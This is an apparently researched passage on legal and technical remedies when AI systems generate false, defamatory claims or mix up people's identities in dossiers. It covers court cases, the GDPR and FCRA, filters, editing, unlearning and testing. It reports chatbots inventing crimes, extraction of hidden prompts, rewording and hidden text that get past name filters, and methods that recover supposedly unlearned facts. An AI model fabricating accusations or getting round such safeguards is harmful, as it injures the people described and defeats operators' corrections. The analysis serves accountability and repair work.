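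One objection is that courts usually assess fault at the moment of publication, as Quinn Emanuel notes, so a later warning can't make an earlier statement malicious. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that created the actual malice rule, the newspaper's refusal to retract didn't prove malice. But the *Times* had printed its advertisement once, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Every answer after the warning is a new publication, made when the company already had notice of the error.

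Another objection is that notices are easy to abuse. A politician could complain about an accurate account of a scandal, and a cautious company would block it without investigating. Courts have cited this problem since the 1990s as a reason not to make websites liable for users' posts once notified. The problem is serious, though a company can reduce it by asking for evidence and checking the statement against its sources.

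Nina Brown, a media law scholar, argued in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that product liability suits the problem better than defamation. A court would ask whether a safer design was available, without having to establish anyone's state of mind. This approach fits the technology well, but American product liability law mainly compensates for physical injuries and damaged property, so courts would have to extend it to cover harm to reputation.

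The hardest question for the notice theory is how much a notice covers. A model that accuses someone of assault in August may invent a shooting in October, and Google could truthfully say that nobody had warned it about a shooting. Starbuck's best reply is that a company is reckless about the next false accusation if it knows its system repeatedly invents crimes about one man and keeps answering questions about him. No court has yet decided whether that is enough.

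Keene may get an answer sooner. As a limited public figure, he too must prove actual malice, and he says that Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of 14 October alleges that on 15 June 2026, about a year after the apologies, an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole. The complaint also cites later answers that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The life sentence claim helps him most, because Google had already called it an error.

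Keene and Starbuck have both won only the right to continue their lawsuits. The Delaware ruling is the weaker precedent because the court there required only that the claim be possible, while federal courts require it to be plausible. For its Delaware motion, Google also agreed to assume that an AI answer can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that question. Even so, both plaintiffs can now seek internal emails and logs, which they couldn't have got through customer service. Neither court appears to have issued a further significant ruling by early December 2026.

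### Damage

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the best evidence of loss so far. In September 2024 its staff found a Google answer stating that the state's attorney general was suing the firm over "deceptive sales practices", a phrase quoted in the company's *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025). The government had never sued it. When staff asked former customers about an unusual number of cancelled contracts, the customers mentioned what they had read on Google, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

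One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River after reading the claims, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River also says that competitors brought up the invented lawsuit in sales talks. Volokh said the company had "got the receipts", according to Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, which adds that Wolf River probably isn't a public figure and so would need to prove only negligence. But the cancellations it has documented are worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it is seeking $110 million to $210 million. The case went back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

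Rejected job applicants rarely have evidence that a false statement in a dossier led to their rejection. A business can ask customers why they cancelled a contract, but employers have good reason not to explain why they rejected someone. Presumed damages, which a jury can award without proof of a specific loss, are therefore important to these applicants. Under the Gertz ruling, a plaintiff must prove actual malice to get them if the statement concerns a matter of public interest.

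A person defamed in a private dossier can sometimes recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. In 1976 the credit reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction firm, had gone bankrupt. A 17-year-old student paid to read court files had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the firm. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a confidential report to a few subscribers wasn't a matter of public concern, so Greenmoss could keep $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proving actual malice. The case is the closest Supreme Court precedent for an AI profile that mixes identities. It suggests that someone harmed by a report to one employer may have an easier claim than a celebrity defamed by a chatbot to millions of people.

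Emotional distress can also count as harm. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, where plaintiffs must prove actual harm. He described his fear of attack and the arrest of someone who had threatened to kill him, and Adams accepted this as sufficient for now.

### The serious-harm test in England and Wales

In England and Wales, section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux* (2019) that courts must look at the publication's actual effect, including who read it, and can't infer serious harm from the words alone.

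Walters would probably have lost under English law too. Tedone argues on Inforrm that a claimant will struggle to show serious harm from a statement to one person who doesn't believe it. But English judges also consider who read the statement, and a false accusation to the one employer who was about to hire someone can be more serious than the same accusation to a thousand strangers.

A claimant who passes the test is better off than in the US, because the defendant has to prove that the statement was true and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. In 2017 the food writer Jack Monroe won £24,000 from the columnist Katie Hopkins, who had confused Monroe with another writer in tweets about the vandalism of war memorials. This was identity mixing by a human, and the claim succeeded even though the tweets were soon gone and Monroe couldn't point to a lost job.

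English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. They can hear a claim over an AI dossier against an American company only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. A claimant who wins may have to collect the money from the company's assets in Britain, because a 2010 US law stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

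### What a winner can obtain

Plaintiffs who win defamation suits mainly get money. American courts are reluctant to order anyone to stop speaking, and they almost never do so before a full hearing. Some will forbid a defendant to repeat a statement that a court has found false, while others refuse even that. Such an order suits a newspaper better than a model, because a model can reword the accusation or, as Copilot did with Bernklau, repeat it after a fix. American plaintiffs generally can't force a company to publish a correction. English courts can order a defendant to publish a summary of the judgment and a website to remove the statement.

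A settlement can include things no court would order. Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the Capitol riot and denied the Holocaust. Meta settled within months and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI. The other terms are secret. Few private people have enough influence to get such an offer.

Some defamation claims go to private arbitration instead of trial. In October 2024 a court sent the aerospace professor's case against Microsoft to arbitration, so it may never produce a public ruling. Many technology companies put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, so a person described in a dossier who also has an account with its provider has reason to read those terms before suing.

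### Dana Weber's claims

Suppose again that Weber lives in Ohio and that an American service sold the profile to the hospital. She is a private person, so she doesn't have to prove actual malice at the outset. But Ohio requires clear and convincing evidence even of negligence, and she has one year to sue.

| Statement | Fact or opinion | Damaging to her reputation | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She belongs to an extremist group | Fact | Yes | Good, since the profile describes her career and so clearly means her |
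| She thinks the town should close its refugee hostel | Fact about her view | Doubtful, as many respectable people may agree | Weak, unless she shows that it makes her look like a biased reporter |
| She is on the far right | Probably opinion | Yes | Poor alone, better if it implies the false membership |
| A court convicted her of fraud in 2019 | Fact | Yes | Best |

The political label is especially hard to sue over in Ohio, whose Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the state constitution protected a columnist who had called a politician a bigot. Weber should therefore present the label as a conclusion drawn from the invented membership. False light, which Ohio has recognised since 2007, won't help much with the hostel, because it requires a statement to reach the public and not just one recruiter.

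Many states also give a privilege against defamation claims to people who share information in good faith for a legitimate common purpose, such as a job reference. The service could claim this privilege for the report, and the recruiter could claim it for forwarding the report to colleagues. In Ohio, she can defeat the privilege by proving actual malice. If she learned of the errors only through the copy the hospital had to send her, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also require her to prove malice.

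A letter to the service is therefore important. It should quote each false sentence and enclose the certificate and the newspaper report. If the service sells the same profile to a second employer after receiving the letter, she has a strong claim over that sale. The letter can't make the first sale malicious. For that sale, she would need an expert to explain what a careful service would have done, such as checking the person's age or city before linking an article to her. Walters lost partly because he had no such evidence.

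If she can show that the profile cost her the job, she can claim the lost pay. If she can't, a jury may still be able to award some damages for the accusation of fraud under Greenmoss, provided she overcomes the privilege. In England she would avoid most of the dispute about fault, but she would need the recruiter's emails to show serious harm. A lawsuit would be slow in either country. Walters waited about two years for a ruling without a trial, and Starbuck waited nine months to learn that his case could continue.

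## Removing the error and checking that it stays out

A court order or successful complaint requires a company to remove a false statement but rarely specifies how. Publishers and engineers can correct the error at several points between the original text and the finished profile, and the right point depends on how the error arose.

| Place | How the correction works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
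| Web source | The publisher corrects the page or adds a note | An accurate page has nothing to correct |
| Search index | The search engine stops listing the page under a person's name | Other searches still find it |
| Stored dossier | The service deletes the statement and anything based on it | The next search brings it back |
| Instructions to the model | The provider adds a rule to the hidden prompt | The model may break the rule or wrongly think it has complied |
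| Output filter | Software outside the model blocks certain answers | Rewording gets past it, and namesakes suffer |
| Model weights | Engineers edit a fact or train the model to forget it | The fact can return, and other answers can get worse |
| Retraining | The developer trains a new model on different text | It costs too much for one person, and a fabrication has no source text to leave out |

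### Web pages, search results and stored files

Correcting the web page works best when the page is wrong. If a newspaper reported a charge but not that prosecutors later dropped it, an updated article gives the right facts to every system that searches the web. When the page is accurate, as Martin Bernklau's court reports were, the publisher can do little. A newspaper could add a note that the Dana Weber in its article isn't the former reporter, but that would be risky. A system that interprets the note correctly would keep the two people apart, while one that only picks up the reporter's name on a page about extremists could repeat the mistake made with Bernklau.

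People in Europe can also ask a search engine to delist a page. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes a search engine's index as a map from words to documents, which is why the company can remove one address from the results for one name. A language model has no such entry to remove. Delisting also leaves the page online, where searches that don't include the name still find it. An agent that splits a background check into many small searches will run many that leave out the name.

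A stored dossier is the easiest thing to correct because it is a record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies be able to trace each generated statement about a person to a source, or mark it as unsupported, so they can find what they have to correct. With such links, a service that deletes a false claim about someone's membership can also find the political label it based on that claim.

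To stop its agent from using the same article for the next customer, the service needs to keep a short note that the article at this web address is about somebody else, even though the note is itself information about Weber.

### Instructions to the model

A provider can change a model's hidden instructions within minutes, for example by adding a rule that the model should decline to answer when it has no evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test on older models in which GPT-4o stopped inventing answers altogether once it was instructed to abstain. GPT-3.5 still invented some, and an additional check on its answers cut the rate only from 6% to 4%.

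A rule that requires evidence helps against fabrications but does little against identity mixing, because a system that has merged two people can point to a real article with the right name in it. A better instruction would require a second matching detail, such as age. Writing the falsehood into the instructions ("never say that Dana Weber belongs to this group") is risky because users sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden prompt.

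### The names ChatGPT refused to produce

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message, and 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt triggered the error, even in the middle of a conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names worked normally in OpenAI's interface for developers, so an output filter in ChatGPT was blocking them, not the model.

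ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, as one of the people jailed for it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggests the name filter may have begun then. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that the company responded to his request by blocking his name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had not asked OpenAI for anything. OpenAI never explained the list, so these reasons remain guesses.

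One of the many people called David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes how a terrorist watch list disrupted his travel and payments for years because a Chechen rebel had once used the name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this was connected to ChatGPT's block on the name. It said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days.

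While the block lasted, it affected every David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. A recruiter who pasted in a David Mayer's CV would have got an error message and might have moved on to the next applicant. The filter also gave strangers a way to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and the chat stopped when ChatGPT read it.

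The filter did little for people with a genuine complaint either. Turley told The New York Times that he had been falsely accused and then "effectively erased". An error message doesn't correct the false accusation, and someone who has already read it may take the silence as confirmation. Microsoft eventually did better for Bernklau with a prepared answer that explained the error.

Techdirt calls hard-coded name filters perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and predicts that the practice can't last. The one real advantage of a filter is speed. If a chatbot is telling people that a man murdered his children, it is better to block his name today than to wait a month for a careful correction, provided that the correction still follows.

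OpenAI now has a form for asking it to keep information about someone out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people without an account can use it too. They have to supply links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs the request against the public interest, says that it can't independently investigate disputed facts, and gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. This process works much better for someone falsely said to have a criminal conviction than for someone falsely said to hold an opinion.

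### An error behind a filter

In its dispute with Robby Starbuck, Meta tried several times to hide an error about him without correcting it. Most of the details are allegations from his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025). He notified Meta on 5 August 2024 that its chatbot was saying he had been at the Capitol riot. On 23 August Meta's lawyer said that the company had improved the system's answers about him and considered the matter closed. Meta released a new model, Llama 3.2, in late September. By early December the chatbot was again telling a relative and a colleague of his that he had been at the riot.

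By April 2025 Meta's chatbot answered written questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." The Wall Street Journal confirmed the refusal with its own checks, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. But when Starbuck asked who had got IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply to change their diversity policies, the chatbot named him, and its next answer repeated the claim about the riot. The filter had evidently checked for his name in the question. It didn't cover the voice version of the chatbot, which had added a guilty plea and Holocaust denial to the story.

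After Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, apologised on X. He also conceded that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem" (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). A company that closes a complaint after blocking a name in one product should expect the same result, because the block has to be added again to each new model, voice feature or app.

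### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes the weights that link a subject to a fact so that the model gives a different answer, for example to correct a wrong birthday. Developers usually test whether the new answer appears, whether it still appears when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated answers stay the same.

*ThinkEval* (2025) tested five leading editing methods on three models, using questions that took several steps to reach the old fact. The methods worked well on direct questions, but indirect ones often still brought out the old fact, and the edits disrupted what the models knew about related facts. An edited model might deny that Dana Weber belongs to an extremist group but still include her in a list of its members. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found that leading methods had limited effect in realistic use.

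Editing can harm answers about other people as well. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested whether models relied on a passage or on their memory when the two conflicted, using only questions about unedited facts. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from about 22% to 34% after editing. A system that writes profiles from web pages depends on this judgment, so correcting one person's entry could make other people's profiles less reliable.

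After 1,000 consecutive edits, three of the five model and method combinations that Anand ran did no better than chance on a general knowledge test, though every edit still appeared to have worked. A provider that checks only the corrected facts would miss this damage.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Most methods continue the model's training with part of the goal reversed. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general form. The developer adjusts the weights to maximise:

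average error on the facts to forget + λ × performance on the facts to keep

The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. Without it, the model would forget far more than it should.

Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details and then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of them. After one method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the right answers had only moved to the bottom of its ranking. When the researchers limited the output to letters and digits and picked the least likely character at each step, they recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes.

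Removing a fact from a model in one language doesn't guarantee its removal in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors in one language, unlearned some of them in the same or a different language, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. A model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions. Unlearning in German cut this by 86 points, but unlearning in English cut it by only 41. For facts learned and tested in Chinese, unlearning in English made no difference on average. The researchers also restored 50% of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answered.

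In Lizzo and Heck (2026), *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in several languages together gives better and more even results, according to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

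Further training can also bring forgotten facts back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions and answers about other authors. When the questions had the same wording as the forgotten ones ("What is the full name of the author born in..."), the forgotten names returned. Other questions about the same authors brought back much less. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the sentence, so training on that form also restored the names.

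When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them, the names did not return during the later training. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 out of 1 on facts it was meant to keep, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Both scores are low, so even the better method damages knowledge the model should keep.

Further training can bring back knowledge that was removed from a model. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of a model's removed knowledge of hazardous biology came back after 200 more training steps. A provider that controls its model can store the weight change that removed an error and reapply it after each round of training, which takes little computation. It cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

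Some facts are harder to remove than others. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. After unlearning, testers could still recover a person's nationality in 82.67% of cases, but an ID number in only 30.67%. Many people share a nationality, so the model can still produce the answer from its training on other people, and some of the recoveries may be lucky guesses. Many people also share membership of a party or movement, so unlearning is poorly suited to removing that fact.

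These experiments mostly used small models and facts that the researchers had added themselves, and Lizzo and Heck warn that information from a model's original training may behave differently. The experiments also study secrets, whereas the test for a falsehood is whether ordinary users see it. A false accusation in a closed model harms nobody if only an engineer choosing the least likely characters can extract it. Any trace of the accusation left after removal matters more in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

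### Retraining and training a model to decline

Xiang and colleagues call retraining from scratch, without the offending text, the most principled way to remove knowledge. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars, so no company will do this for one complaint. But when companies train new models anyway, they can leave out pages that repeat a known falsehood. This helps only when the falsehood is in the training text, so it would not help in cases like those of Arve Hjalmar Holmen and Bernklau.

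A more promising use of new training is to teach the model to decline questions about people it knows little about, although it will then also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 5 wrong answers and 495 right ones, and the bolder model gives 800 wrong and 7,200 right. A person described in a dossier would choose the cautious model, but few customers would pay for it.

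Real models can fall between such extremes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training can greatly reduce wrong answers without severe losses, especially in larger models. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the more cautious model also lost very few right answers.

Developers have less control over a model's caution than this suggests, because models trained to abstain tend to answer a similar share of questions whatever rewards are used in training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* instead recommends estimating the model's confidence separately, which lets a provider choose the cut-off. The provider could then require far more confidence for a criminal accusation than for a job title. However, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026)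 points out that a confident answer can still be false. A mix-up between two people with the same name may produce a very confident false answer.

### Why an error comes back

An error can return when the provider changes the system or when the web changes. A new model has different weights, so earlier edits are lost unless the provider repeats them, and it may have been trained on pages that repeat the old falsehood. A new search can find a page that an earlier one missed. The system can also stop searching, which matters in Holmen's case because noyb suspects, according to heise, that the data behind the murder story are still in ChatGPT's training text. Neowin repeated his question for *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, and ChatGPT's answer mentioned business owners called Arve Holmen and acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were the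 same person. That answer is good, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT would write with search switched off.

A fix can work at first and later fail, as Jimmy Keene alleges happened about a year after Google's apologies. A provider should keep a list of corrections and recheck them whenever it changes the model, the hidden prompt, the filters or the search system.

### Reaching the copies

Correcting the system does not change the answers it has already given. A company that sells reports can write to each buyer, and European and American law can require it to do so. A chatbot provider could place a notice in the stored conversation, where the user would see it on reopening the chat. The notice should quote the false sentence, state that it is false, and ask the reader to tell anyone else who received it. A notice with only the words "We have updated our answer about this person" would not help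 a recruiter who has forgotten the old answer.

The provider can't remove screenshots of its false answers that people have posted elsewhere. According to Starbuck's complaint against Meta, two users' posts on X with the false answers drew more than 2,320 views. In October 2024 the risk consultancy Resolver published an intelligence report on Starbuck for companies. His lawyers believe the report relied partly on Meta's chatbot, but they offer no direct proof. The person described has to write to such republishers separately, and the most useful thing to enclose is a letter from the provider admitting the error.

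A public correction can reach people whom nobody can identify. According to the complaint, ChatGPT and Grok both told users there was no evidence Starbuck was at the riot, and traced the claim to an error by Meta's chatbot. Both chatbots had found the denials by searching the web. But publicity can also spread the accusation, as happened to Bernklau. For a private person whose profile reached one employer, a letter to that employer is usually better.

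### A test of the repair

A provider that says it has fixed an error should be able to show how it checked. These steps make up a reasonable test.

1. Run the test on the uncorrected system first. If it can't find an error that is known to be there, a clean result later means nothing.
2. Use many wordings, including the original prompt, neutral questions, leading questions and descriptions that leave out the name.
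3. Ask in several languages, at least one of them in a different script.
4. Test with web search, without it, and with the misleading page supplied on purpose. On a day when the search engine doesn't return that page, a live test can't show how the system would handle it.
5. Record refusals and missing true facts, since a system that refuses every question about the person would otherwise get a perfect score. Check that people with the same name still get normal answers.
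6. Report the worst condition as well as the average, with an upper limit on the error rate for each main condition.
7. Repeat the test after each update.

The sixth step often changes the verdict. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, judged unlearning methods by their worst result across many paraphrases and formats, and found many of the methods less effective than earlier tests had suggested. The worst result matters because a user needs only one wording that brings the error back.

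No test of this kind proves that the information is gone. Lizzo and Heck make this point about unlearning, and it applies equally to filters and instructions. The test supports a narrower, checkable statement, such as "under these conditions, fewer than 2% of profiles contain the error".

### Testing the repair of Dana Weber's profile

Suppose the profiling service has deleted the four false statements about Weber and now checks that an article matches a person's age and city before its agent uses it. The service gives the old version, which lacks this check, the article about the other Dana Weber and Weber's own report of the council meeting, and has it write 50 profiles. Thirty contain at least one of the four errors, counting softened versions and any guess about her politics, so the test can detect them.

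In the broad part of the test, the service looks for weak spots by running 20 requests five times each in German, English and Russian, which produces 300 profiles. Two of them contain the extremist group, an average of 0.7%. Both errors came from the same English request, which asked about "the reporter who covered the hostel meeting" without giving her name. The error rate for that request was 40%, two errors in five runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The new check had not run on it because it ran only when the customer typed a name.

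The service repairs this and starts again from zero, adding some new wordings so that it doesn't test only the requests it has just fixed. This time all 300 profiles are clean, so the average error rate across the 60 combinations is probably below 1%. But with only five profiles per combination, any single combination could still fail up to 45% of the time.

The service therefore tests the four most important conditions in depth. For one condition, 149 clean profiles would put the error rate below 2% with 95% confidence. But if each of the four limits had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could approach 20%. To keep that combined chance to 5%, the service allows each limit a 1.25% chance, which requires ln(0.0125) / ln(0.98), or 217, clean profiles per condition.

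| Condition | Profiles | Errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard order, both misleading articles supplied | 217 | 0 | 2% |
| "Any red flags?", both articles supplied | 217 | 0 | 2% |
| Standard order, search switched off | 217 | 0 | 2% |
| Standard order, live search, 7 a day for 31 days | 217 | 0 | About 8% |

The limit for live search is higher because profiles from the same day aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the 217 profiles are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones. If 20 customers a year order a profile of Weber, a 2% error rate means one false profile every two and a half years, and 8% means one or two a year. The service can't honestly promise her more than the live result supports, although the clean runs with both articles supplied make these particular errors less likely to return.

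She should also ask what else changed. Her eight years as a reporter should still appear in the profile, and orders for other people called Dana Weber should still go through. If her score stays the same after the deletions, the service should explain why.

Both parts together require 1,168 profiles. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported a price of less than $3 per profile for their agent. At that price, the test would cost at most about $3,500, which a company can afford but Weber can't. If she ordered five profiles herself and all were clean, she would know only that the error rate is probably below 45%. She should therefore ask the service for its results, including the dates, system version, wordings and counts.

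After each update, the service can repeat a smaller test, with 59 profiles in each of the three conditions without live search, 177 in all. If an error appears in 5% of the profiles generated under one condition, the test has a 95% chance of catching it there. If the test finds an error, the service stops selling profiles of Weber until it has found the cause, and writes to everyone who has bought one since the last test that found no error.

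## Choosing remedies when dossiers are made in large numbers

If a service produces a million dossiers with 20 claims in each, and 1% of the claims are false, the dossiers contain 200,000 false claims. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the dossiers (1 − 0.99^20) contain at least one, so about 182,000 people have a false claim in their dossier. The test of Dana Weber's corrected profile cost up to $3,500. At that price, running the same test for all 182,000 people would cost about $640 million.

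Real errors cluster, however. If each affected dossier has ten false claims out of 20, the same 200,000 errors fall on only 20,000 people. Fewer people then have a reason to complain, but each has a much worse profile.

### When only people who find the error can complain

A complaints process corrects an error only if the person learns of it, complains, and gets the company to act. Suppose that half of those who learn of an error complain, and that the company corrects 80% of the errors they report. Both figures are guesses, and both are probably too high.

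| People who learn what their dossier contains | False claims corrected | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 199,200 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 196,000 |
| 25% | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 100% | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Even if everyone saw their own dossier, most errors would remain. In the 5% row, complaints remove 2% of the false claims. A check before sale that caught 10% of them would remove five times as many, and halving the error rate would remove 25 times as many.

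Even the 5% row may be optimistic. CRIF, a credit reference agency, holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost all adults in Austria and sells scores on them to banks, phone companies and online shops. Almost nobody there has heard of it, according to noyb, which is suing the company.

### The three bodies of law side by side

| | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Defamation law in the US |
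|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Handling data about an identifiable person | Selling reports meant for decisions on jobs, credit or insurance | A damaging false statement of fact that reaches someone else |
| Who must act first | The controller, though in practice the person usually has to ask | The seller, by checking, and the employer, by sending a copy before a rejection | The person described |
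| Standard of accuracy | Accurate for the purpose, with every reasonable step taken | "Maximum possible accuracy" through reasonable procedures | The gist must be true |
| Proof needed | For a correction, evidence that the statement is wrong; for money, a breach and harm | For a deletion, only a dispute that the seller can't resolve by verifying the entry; for money, negligence and a loss, or a wilful violation | Falsity, publication, fault and usually harm |
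| What the person obtains | A copy, correction or erasure, notice to recipients, usually little money | A copy, deletion, notice to employers, and losses or $100 to $1,000 | Money, rarely an order |
| Does it reach a dossier the person never sees? | Yes, if an authority investigates | Yes, if an employer obeys the rule on copies or a regulator investigates | No, because nobody sues |
| Does it reach a stored dossier that nobody has received? | Yes | The person can dispute it but rarely gets damages in federal court | No |

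The GDPR has the widest reach. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is the best at exposing errors because it requires the employer to send the report to the person it describes, who is most likely to spot them. Defamation law can lead to the largest damages for someone who lost a job, but only if that person finds out about the error.

### Telling people that a dossier exists

Article 14 of the EU's GDPR already requires a company that collects data about someone from other sources to tell that person within a month, or when it first passes the data on if that is sooner. A service that sells Dana Weber's profile would have to notify her by the time the recruiter receives it. Companies are exempt if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but they must then make the notice public instead. According to noyb, CRIF informs people only in exceptional cases because it considers informing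 everyone too cumbersome.

That excuse is weak for a hiring report, because the recruiter has the applicant's email address and can forward the whole profile in a minute. If such notices raised the share of people who see their dossier from 5% to 80%, complaints would remove 64,000 false claims instead of 4,000, assuming the rates of complaint and success stayed the same.

A chatbot provider, by contrast, would have to work out which Dana Weber an answer was about before notifying her, and it might send an accusation to the wrong one. The notice would also reveal that somebody had been asking about her. For chatbots, better answers and regular testing will do more good than notices.

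### Keeping a source for every claim

A service can refuse to print any claim unless it has stored a passage that supports it. This stops fabrications, as does instructing the model to rely on evidence, but neither remedy stops the service from mixing up different people. The service should therefore also store the second detail that links the page to the person.

Storing a dossier's sources makes every later remedy easier. The person it describes can see at once where an error came from, the company can find other dossiers that used the same page, and an auditor can check a claim without repeating the search. Stored sources can also be used as evidence against the company, which is a reason to make storage compulsory.

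### Human checks before a decision

Checking every claim by hand is impractical. At one minute per claim, 20 million claims would take about 333,000 hours, or nearly 200 people working for a year. But most claims are job titles and degrees, which do little harm if wrong. Suppose 2% of the claims concern crimes, politics, health or membership of a group, and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking only those would take about 33,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year, and at $30 an hour would cost about $1 per dossier.

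Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that rest on automated processing alone. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) describes two rulings on the German credit agency SCHUFA. In one, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score already counts as such a decision if the customer relies heavily on it. A profiling service that rates job applicants therefore can't assume that it falls outside Article 22 because a recruiter makes the final choice. The credit agency CRIF argues that its score isn't "decisive" for its customers, but the privacy group noyb replies that the score often determines whether someone gets a contract.

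A check is only worth paying for if the checker opens the source. Someone who sees a finished profile with a warning label at the top will tend to agree with the label. Showing the checker the article and the applicant's details, with the names removed, would be better. Even careful checkers disagree, as they did in the Chicago study, so a human check lowers the error rate, but not to zero.

### Limits on use

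A limit on how data may be used protects people whether or not a dossier is accurate, so nobody has to prove an error. Austria's Supreme Court recently enforced such a limit against CRIF, which had produced credit scores using personal details that address publishers had collected for advertising. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), the court found that this violated the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, under which a company generally may not reuse data for an unrelated purpose.

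The same principle could restrict a service that turns posts from a hobby forum into a hiring report. It fits newspaper articles less well, because newspapers publish them for anyone to read. A simpler limit would bar services from including political labels in hiring reports, which would have kept "far right" out of Weber's profile.

Limits on how a report is used are hard to enforce from outside, because a recruiter can reject an applicant over a forbidden label and give a different reason. Checking what the seller puts in the report is much easier.

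### Audits

An auditor can estimate a 1% error rate to within 0.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, by checking about 4,200 randomly chosen claims, each from a different dossier. That number is nearly the same for a million dossiers as for a hundred million. At five minutes per claim, the work takes about 350 hours, or two months for one person. An audit of this size finds common faults, such as matching by name alone, but will probably miss an error that affects only one person.

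Outside audits are valuable because the company normally chooses what an auditor sees. noyb has found a way to run one with access requests. According to its *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, noyb pooled the answers thousands of people received from CRIF and obtained more than 28,000 scores. It planned to compare these with the people's actual finances, with help from a professor of financial mathematics. Its early impression was that the scores had little to do with people's finances. noyb says that for about 90% of the people in the database, CRIF has no financial information and relies on address, age and gender.

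People who volunteer for a campaign against a company may differ from the other people it has dossiers on, so a sample of volunteers can be misleading. Sampling volunteers would still work well for dossiers, because each volunteer knows better than any auditor whether a claim about them is true.

### Orders from regulators

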